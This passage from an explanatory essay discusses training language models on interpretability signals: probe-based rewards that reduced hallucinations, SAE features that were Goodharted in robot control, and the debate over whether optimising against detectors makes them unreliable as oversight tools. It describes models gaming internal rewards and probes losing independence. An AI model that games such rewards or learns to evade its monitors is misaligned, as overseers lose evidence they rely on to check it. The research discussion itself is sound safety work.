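All these repairs assume that the reward is mostly right. For some behaviours, developers have no practical reward at all. Checking a claim about a historical figure's life, for example, takes expertise or a web search, which Goodfire argues are too slow and expensive for reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) takes the reward from the model's own activations instead.

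A model may represent a statement as doubtful even while making it. A probe that detects this can score answers without looking anything up. If the probe gives one answer a 0.8 chance of containing a false claim and another a 0.2 chance, the second earns more reward. Prasad and colleagues trained a model with such a signal, and its hallucinations fell by 58%. They also used the model's internal features to choose the most reliable of several answers, so training alone may not account for all of the reduction.

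A feature can be easy to interpret and still be a poor reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested SAE features as a reward for Octo-Base, a network that controls simulated robots. The features reflected the task and its stages, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. Choosing actions by these features greatly increased the internal reward but did not make the robot succeed more often. The features indicated success in ordinary behaviour but stopped being useful when the researchers selected for them. Rewarding length because good answers tend to be long is the same mistake. Robot control differs greatly from language, but developers should still measure the real outcome separately whenever they use features as a reward.

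### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Many AI safety researchers object to using an interpretability signal as a training target, and some call it "the most forbidden technique". Their main concern is that optimising against a detector can make it less reliable.

The objection is strongest where developers have no other way to check the model. If a developer can verify an answer with a test or a search, losing a probe does limited harm. But when outputs look good and nobody can verify them, activations may be the only evidence left, and they are no longer independent evidence once the developer has trained on them. Validation images lose their independence in the same way after guiding many choices between classifiers. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* applies the objection to Goodfire's programme, but leaves open whether Goodfire's methods differ enough to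 avoid the problem.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues the other side. Ordinary training teaches everything that a dataset rewards, including accidental habits. If a developer trains a model on correct maths written in the style of a pirate, Goodfire can break down the resulting update into SAE features, some related to maths and others to pirate speech. It wants developers to be able to keep the maths features and reject the pirate ones. It accepts that simply deleting the unwanted part of the update fails. Similarly, when Grant and colleagues removed the push towards evil, the model became evil anyway. Goodfire says other algorithms can make the selection work, at least for fairly simple behaviours.

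Goodfire also accepts that naive training against a probe fails, but argues that the result depends on the design. In the hallucination work, the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so training cannot change the activations the probe was built to read. The model being trained can earn a higher reward only by writing different text. Goodfire reports that this method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another, to keep the test independent.

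This is evidence against a blanket rule, but it concerns one behaviour and comes from a company that sells such tools. Hallucinations are also a favourable case because researchers can check a sample of claims against outside sources. A probe for deception would be harder to test because nobody has a comparable set of right answers. Using separate techniques for training and testing would help only if they fail in different ways, and two probes that read the same activations might share a weakness.

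Other researchers defend studying these methods without recommending that companies use them now. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Neel Nanda, who has worked on such methods, is unsure whether using them in frontier models would be a net benefit, but thinks they could help a great deal with safety and that failing to investigate them would be a mistake. Nanda sees little immediate risk because the methods would be very awkward to add to current training systems. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with the critics about the straightforward version for language models, but supports research on other designs. It notes that the brain's reward seems to depend on its own internal representations, since people can feel rewarded by believing that a distant friend is happy.

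The two sides disagree less about using a signal to find faults. A developer who uses a probe to find a broken test, then fixes the test, has not rewarded the model for a lower probe reading. But repeatedly changing the environment and keeping the run with the lowest reading is a weak form of optimisation, so the developer should judge the final model by something other than the probe. GRAFT falls between these uses because its monitor affects what the kept parameters learn without changing the reward. However, in the small environments its anchor was the original task with a penalty for flagged attempts, which exposed the kept parameters to some of the pressure that GRAFT was designed to avoid.
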